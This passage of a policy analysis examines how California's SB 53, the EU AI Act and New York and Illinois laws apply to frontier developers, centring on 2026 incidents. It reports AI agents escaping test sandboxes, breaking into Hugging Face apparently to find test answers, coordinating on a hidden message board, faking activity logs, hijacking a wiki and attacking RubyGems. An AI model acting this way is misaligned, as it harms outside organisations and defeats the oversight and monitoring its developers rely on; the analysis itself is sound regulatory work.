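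Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework required by law may protect a developer less than it hopes. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that the law binds it only to the framework it publishes to comply. Even if that is right, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could still break the law.

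If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February, as the Midas Project's first allegation assumes, replacing it in May looks like a material modification that needed a published justification. In its announcement, OpenAI explains the purpose of the new framework but does not compare the commitments in the two documents or explain why any of the earlier ones should no longer bind the company.

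### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second set of allegations concerns the new framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models rated them under the Preparedness Framework instead of giving risk tiers. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to the findings it publishes in system cards.

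OpenAI's framework commits it to less than Forlini describes. According to Forlini, OpenAI commits to placing each model in one of three tiers for each of four risks, with set safeguards for every tier. But the framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". OpenAI also does not say that it will publish a model's tier, only that it will provide "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports.

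The missing tier label hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and the definition of that rating matches Tier 3. Readers can also work out the tier for biological and chemical weapons, where the upper two tiers match the High and Critical levels of the older policy.

For loss of control, however, the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which includes tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and warns that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. These findings are relevant, but a reader cannot derive a tier from them because they describe how the model tends to behave, and the tiers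 depend mainly on what a model can do, such as evade monitoring.

The Midas Project's case is therefore weak if it is based only on the missing labels. OpenAI can reply that it uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that the tests it published are the details it promised. This reply holds only if the alignment section counts as a summary of the loss-of-control assessment that the framework describes.

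That is doubtful, because OpenAI also states in the framework, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its framework, and of their results. If OpenAI made this estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it should have published a summary of the result. If it did not make one, it seems to have departed from its framework. A comparison with an older model is not an estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be.

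The AI Office may already know which of these happened. OpenAI's framework treats the reports that the EU and California require as one document with two names. In the EU version, OpenAI must justify accepting each systemic risk, including loss of control. California's Attorney General could ask OpenAI for that report and compare it with the system card.

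## Incident reporting

Safety frameworks and model reports cover the problems a developer expects. The EU, California and New York also require developers to report incidents to the government, but mostly only after they have caused serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and California's emergency office concluded that state law did not require a report.

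### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU's term is "serious incident". The AI Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
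- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate reporting duty, so developers of general-purpose models can use it only by analogy.

California uses the term "critical safety incident", and New York copied its definition. There are four kinds:

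1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

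Only the fourth kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The states' list also leaves out much that the EU's includes. If a chatbot's advice led one user to take a fatal overdose, the developer might have to report the death in the EU, because the Act covers indirect causes. The developer would not have to report it in California or New York, because nobody had stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model.

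### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. The table compares these deadlines with those in the two state laws.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
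| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and evidence of its role, the developer's response, advice to the authorities | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California |
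| Later reports | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional | Optional |
| Confidentiality | Confidential | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

New York's shorter deadline is also harder to postpone. A developer in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, whereas in New York the deadline starts once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Business groups objected even to California's 15 days because a developer may not know all the facts by then, according to the floor analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California's law largely addresses this concern by requiring only a short statement at first and letting the developer amend it later.

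The EU asks for much more. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that this is untested in practice.

In California, the emergency office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's office must consider sending the reports it receives to the state's attorney general. The public can also report incidents in both states, but officials have to review only the developers' reports.

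### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the models to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open-source AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

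Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported, and agents also faked parts of their activity logs. KQED initially reported that the attack lasted hours. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI, says it lasted about two and a half days.

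Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role within a week of Hugging Face's announcement. It also says it had seen irregular activity as early as May.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

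Two of the four results in the EU definition are easy to rule out, because nobody is known to have died or been hurt and the attack did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. The other two are arguable. The theft of customers' data could count, since EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, but it was unclear in July whether the agents had taken any. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might be serious harm to property, but the Act does not define how much damage is serious.

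The Code seems to require a report more clearly, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. But the Act's definition has no category for such breaches, and a voluntary code cannot add one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

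OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, even though it could have argued that the duty did not apply because the model mainly responsible had never been on the market. According to a Commission official quoted in Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

California reached a different result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. Nobody was injured through access to a frontier model's weights, and the attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt as a result.

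The fourth kind of incident is harder to rule out. Agents that fake their activity logs are deceiving whoever relies on those logs to monitor them. KQED says that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

The state's better argument is that the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An attack on one company that causes limited damage might not meet that test. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. The statute does not say how much the risk must increase, or compared with what, so California could reasonably have decided that OpenAI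 had to report.

Snow also testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only during that investigation, it arguably had 15 days from then to decide whether the fourth category applied. The emergency office did not address this question in its later statement to Mission Local, saying only that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

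New York's law, which was not yet in force, would produce the same arguments.

### How the definition became so narrow

Lawmakers amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's supporters made to address opposition. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incidents "to those that actually result in harm".

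The committee did not name the categories, but the final text requires "death or bodily injury" only in the two covering unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. This requirement decided the Hugging Face case, because without it any loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable, and OpenAI could hardly have denied losing control of one.

The amendment fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. The California Legislature found that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". But the final definition delays reports of loss of control until somebody has been hurt.

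New York narrowed its definition too, replacing it with California's in the March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act. The act as first passed covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model autonomously doing things no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had asked its models to hack only within the test.

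Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but, since the attack, has called for strengthening SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### RubyGems and the missing EU report

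RubyGems is a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May 2026 it came under attack and suspended new registrations for four days. Ruby Central, which runs it, removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

Four months later, three independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the agents had sought files similar to those in another incident OpenAI had already confirmed. The researchers also reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was behind the attack. Willison (2026) suggested in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own records or knew about it and kept quiet.

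OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. It said they did so only to get internet access for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report. A spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Both Euractiv and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treat the report as required under EU rules. But Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

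Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on how serious the attack was and when the company learned of it. If the agents tried to exploit security flaws in a registry that many programmers rely on, and forced it to close registrations for four days, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's five-day deadline would then have passed by 18 September, even if OpenAI first learned of the attack from the researchers a week earlier. If the main harm was the cost of the clean-up, OpenAI could argue that this was too small to count, or that it still had several days left to report because the Code allows 15 days for serious harm to property. It could not argue that the attack predated the reporting duty, which had applied since August 2025.

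The incident OpenAI had already confirmed involved a dormant German-language wiki. For two months in the spring, OpenAI agents used it to exchange messages and made about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received a report on this incident but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's article says OpenAI did not report the incident. TNW's account is more specific because it attributes the confirmation to a named official, citing Reuters.

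The date matters because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they acknowledged it on 5 September. But it is unclear which reporting deadline would have applied. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, and TNW notes that the EU rules set no obvious deadline for misbehaviour without a concrete consequence.

### What developers disclosed voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers, the organisations their models attacked, or outside researchers. The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September Google announced that one of its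 Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, after misidentifying them as part of it.

In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents.

OpenAI published further cases in September, and an internal framework intended to speed up disclosure. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune. These accounts are useful, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, and the public has only the company's description of what happened in most of them.

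Affected organisations often waited a long time to be notified. Ruby Central went four months without hearing from OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

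The reporting rules in the EU, California and New York would not have shortened these delays much, even if every incident had qualified. They require developers to inform the authorities but leave any duty to inform victims to other laws, such as those on data breaches.

### Near misses and the cost of trivial reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Code calls for data on near misses only in the report on a serious incident, and only if they seem connected to that incident. The states require reports of near misses only when they involve deception of the fourth kind.

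The events of 2026 are a good reason to go further. OpenAI's agents were already misusing outside systems in the spring, and the attack on RubyGems came two months before the July attack on Hugging Face. A report in May would have given officials time to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests and whether other developers had the same weakness. It might not have prevented the July attack, but under the current definitions the authorities had little reason to expect any warning.

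Too broad a rule would bury those warnings in trivial reports. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file has also done something no user requested, and this must happen constantly. If developers had to report every such case, officials would spend their time sorting the reports, and lawyers would learn to write ones that satisfied the rule but revealed little. The floor analysis of SB 53 estimated that the emergency office's existing duties under the bill might already cost it low millions of dollars a year. Business groups also worried that the office's files on internal risks would attract criminals and foreign governments, and detailed near-miss reports would be at least as attractive to them.

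*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals for incident reporting conflict in design and policy goals. A system meant to help with emergencies needs a few fast reports, while one meant to reveal patterns needs many reports but can wait for them, so the same rule does not have to serve both purposes.

A workable compromise would be to keep the short deadlines for serious incidents and have developers submit a log of near misses every three months. Large developers in California already send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments on roughly that schedule, so they could include the log. The log could be limited to cases where a model left its test environment, entered an outside system without permission, or interfered with its own monitoring. It would then include the RubyGems and German wiki cases but not the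 deleted file.

The number of entries looks manageable. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. If ten developers each had that many cases in a year, the state would receive about 200 short entries a quarter. The total would grow as companies ran more agents, but similar cases could share an entry, as the Code already allows for similar serious incidents.

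The bigger problem is that a developer can report only what it notices. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and outsiders traced the wiki and RubyGems incidents to OpenAI. A wider duty could reward poor monitoring, because a company that looked less carefully would have less to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

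A duty to notify affected organisations would also help. It would apply whenever a developer learned that its model had entered another organisation's systems without permission, so nobody would first have to decide whether the harm was serious. The affected organisation could then search its own records for anything the developer had missed.

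## Models in testing or used only inside the company

Some of the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were unreleased models that their developers were testing at the time. The European Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model at that stage. California's SB 53 does apply, but what developers tell the state about risks from internal use is confidential.

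### Why the period before release matters

A developer has a new model for weeks or months before its customers do. Staff test it and may also use it to write code and run experiments. Some models never go on sale, for instance because they cost too much to run or were only a step towards a better one.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can be dangerous before it is released. In August 2026, OpenAI said the unreleased model had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Astra went on the EU market on 3 September.

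A model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release. Testers often switch off its safeguards, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal agent may also have access to the developer's source code, computing clusters and the weights of other models, which no customer can reach.

There are also arguments against regulating models during this period. Developers change unfinished models constantly, and fully assessing every version would take much of their time. They also discover dangerous abilities through testing, so a law that made tests legally risky could lead them to test less.

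### The Commission's reading of the AI Act

The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, also start the model's lifecycle at that run. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model.

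The Act gives this reading some support. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to assess the dangers that arise from a model's "development" as well as those from its release and use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* connects the lifecycle reading to the Act's explanatory preamble, where Recitals 114 and 115 call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends, and there would be little reason for this if the whole Act applied only from release.

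### The case against that reading

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers developers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market.

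Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. The definition is more awkward for the Commission than Article 2(8), because Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models. If a model in testing does not count as one, the word "development" in Article 55 has no effect until release.

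*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act likewise says that developers' duties should apply "once" their models are on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this definition well, even though a model hacked a real company, because OpenAI meant its test to stay inside an isolated environment.

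Most of these provisions would make sense under a compromise reading, in which the duties cover the development period but bind the developer only if it releases the model. The AI Office could then penalise a developer after release for having ignored dangers during training. But it could not act while the dangerous work was going on, and the duties would not apply to a model that was never released.

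### When staff use the model for other work

The research exemption is weaker if employees also use the model for ordinary work, such as reviewing the company's contracts, because Recital 97 limits the exemption to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but keeps other systems within the Act even when researchers use them. A general coding agent would therefore not be exempt just because the developer's scientists use it for AI research.

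The Commission would still have to show that the model was on the market. It could argue this in three steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes starting to use the system itself in the EU.
2. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market.
3. Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

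On this argument, the duties would begin the day engineers in a developer's Dublin office started using an unreleased model through an internal coding tool. If only staff in San Francisco used it, the argument's first step would fail.

The second and third steps depend on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, and the Act's definition of placing on the market requires the developer to supply the model. The critics' argument has a similar weakness because the word "once" also comes from Recital 97, but they can also cite Article 2(8), which is binding.

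### Facts that could decide a case

| Fact | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| A version built on the same pre-training run is already on the EU market | Commission |
| The model comes from a new pre-training run, and the developer has released nothing built on it | Critics |
| Staff in the EU use the model for ordinary company work | Commission |
| Only testers outside the EU use the model | Critics |
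| The developer later releases the model in the EU | Commission |
| The developer abandons the model without releasing it | Critics |

The first fact is probably the most important. Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU in March, and in July a more capable version built on the same pre-training run escapes from its test environment. The two versions count as one model under the guidelines. That model has been on the market since March, so the exemption for testing before release no longer applies. The developer could argue that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and that a version with far greater abilities is a different product.

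*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released it in July, so the Commission would need to know whether European customers had access before the attack. For the more capable unreleased model, the Commission would need to know whether OpenAI had built it on the same pre-training run as any model already on sale.

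Treating successive versions as one model could also help a developer. If the escaped version was built on a model that was on the EU market before August 2025, the developer could accept the Commission's argument and claim the 2027 deadline for older models.

The critics have the better case on a wholly new model that a developer is only testing, because Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing and the guidelines cannot change that. The Commission's case is stronger for a new version of a model already on sale, and arguable for an unreleased model that staff in the EU use for ordinary work.

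A developer that has signed the Code of Practice has a weaker objection in practice, because signatories have agreed to test models during development. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping such commitments. A signatory could still reply that a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

The AI Office is already asking about this period. Constantin reported that the office's first requests for information included the question of whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

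### California's confidential summaries

California avoids most of this dispute because SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not the developer has released it. A large developer's safety framework has to cover internal use as well as release.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes this as a recurring duty. Under the statute, summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not have to send them.

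These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to make such assessments public. The office's anonymised yearly report covers critical safety incidents, so it does not have to include any information about the summaries.

Business groups objected even to the confidential version because they had security concerns and thought a report every three months was unnecessary. They cited the report of the governor's expert working group in support, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

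The passage they chose is a better argument for partial publication. The working group wrote that general details about a model's risks "can be made public without undermining security", and advised caution about specific vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore disclose that an internal model had crossed a hacking threshold and keep the details confidential. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, though no law required disclosure before release.

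The summaries might also miss an event like the Hugging Face attack. They cover a developer's assessments of what could go wrong, so the state learns of an escape only if the developer includes it in an assessment or it qualifies as a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not define "internal use," so a developer could argue that a hacking test is an evaluation and not a use of the model.

OpenAI says it noticed irregular activity by its agents in May 2026. On the normal three-month schedule, a summary would have been due around the start of July, about two weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. The public cannot find out whether that summary mentioned the activity, or whether OpenAI had chosen a different schedule.

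New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks to cover internal use. Under the act, a large developer must register before it develops a frontier model in the state.

### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI made two requests:

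- Developers should have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.
- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around the developer's internal controls.

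The definition fits the Hugging Face attack but would leave out other incidents. The takeover of the German wiki would not qualify because the agents stole nothing, so no confidential information was at stake. A model that sabotaged its own developer's research would not qualify either, because the definition covers only harm to third parties. Monitoring would also do little for the state unless lawmakers widened the definition of a critical safety incident to require developers to report what they found.

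Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025 it had warned Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

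The strength of the objection depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's heavier duties do, start-ups would be exempt. Even if the duties applied to every frontier developer, a company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to monitor its own tests.

In September, Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that the attack had proved the critics of his earlier bill wrong. Around the same time, he and the sponsors of New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws called on developers to agree to pace their work until safety research catches up, with outside parties verifying the agreement. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, says the pact would not replace legislation. It could cover unreleased models,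 but only at companies that chose to join.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but no amendment on models in training appears to have followed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, according to Mission Local's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* (2026), so another legislator will have to sponsor a new bill. OpenAI also backed four other California bills, on safety assessments, auditors, children's chatbots and biological threats. As the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes them, none is aimed at models in training.

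Others have proposed regulating development more directly. Congressman Ro Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the Hugging Face attack. In Europe, Pandit wants regulators to clarify what they can demand after an incident, which might include cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

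A smaller change would be to make existing duties apply earlier. California and New York already expect large developers to review a model before using it extensively inside the company. Lawmakers could require a confidential version of the transparency report at that point and the public version at release. They would have to define "extensively", perhaps by the number of staff or agents using the model, because otherwise each developer would decide when the duty began.

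## Independent checks on what developers say

Almost everything in a safety framework or model report comes from the developer. The EU's Code of Practice requires independent evaluators to test most models with systemic risk, and a new Illinois law requires annual audits of large developers starting in 2028. California and New York require neither, so they depend heavily on employees to report false claims.

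### What it takes to check one claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model does not reach the company's cyber tier. In the earlier hacking example, this claim depended on a score of 39% against a cut-off of 40%. An outsider would need several kinds of access to confirm the claim.

| Question | Access needed | Who might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model really score 39%? | Logs of all 600 attempts | Evaluator or auditor |
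| Could better testers get a higher score? | The model without its refusals, computing power and several weeks | Evaluator |
| Is the tested version the one customers use? | Training and release records | Auditor |
| Had the model already trained on these challenges? | Training data | Evaluator or auditor |
| Did the developer leave out worse results? | Internal messages and staff | Auditor, or an employee who already knows |

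Anyone with an ordinary account can disprove the claim by getting the model to solve enough of the challenges. A failed attempt is only weak evidence for the claim, because the model may have refused challenges it could solve.

Evaluators test the model, while auditors check whether the company followed its rules. An auditor could confirm that the logs match the published score without noticing that the testers had used poor tools. Even if an evaluator got a much higher score, that would not show whether the developer already knew the model could score that high.

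### Outside evaluators in the EU

The AI Office can evaluate models itself, but the Code relies first on evaluators whom the developer appoints. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk than one the developer can use as a reference, so it qualifies for the lighter path.
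- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and promptly notified those it identified, but still could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. In its model report, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator or, if no outside evaluator took part, how it met the conditions for an exception.

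The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer could set security conditions that no small research group can meet and then report that it found nobody suitable. The Code does not specify how much extra uncertainty to allow for, and even a small allowance can change the result. In the hacking example, lowering the cut-off by two percentage points would have put the model over it.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must share the models' written reasoning too, if it is available. Only models on the lighter path are exempt.

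A signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. This access would let a skilled group try to beat the 39% score, but it would not show them the developer's own logs or whether the developer had left out worse results.

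### What California and New York ask about evaluators

A large developer in California or New York must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by reporting that none did.

An earlier version of SB 53, included in the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to disclose much more. They would have had to report how long outside assessors had the model before release, whether the assessors were independent, and any limits the developer placed on the assessment or on what the assessors could tell the public and officials. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether assessors tested the model for a month without restrictions or had two days with a model that refused most requests.

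### The audit clause California removed

The same committee added annual audits to SB 53 in July 2025, with the first due in 2030. An independent auditor would have determined whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $10,000.

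The question about unclear passages would have been especially useful. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should have flagged the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before a release depended on it.

The audit clause in California's SB 53 lasted about six weeks. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the Assembly Appropriations Committee as approving the bill with amendments on 29 August. Within days, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that lawmakers had removed the audits and that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify".

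The privacy committee's September analysis lists the deletion among changes made "to address opposition concerns", without saying whose concerns or what they were. The objection the committee had recorded in July was that there were too few qualified auditors. It had chosen 2030 to give the profession more than four years to grow, so the deletion went further than that objection required.

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

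Illinois became the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act applies to developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds that trigger California's heavier duties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, explain each way the developer fell short, and recommend improvements.

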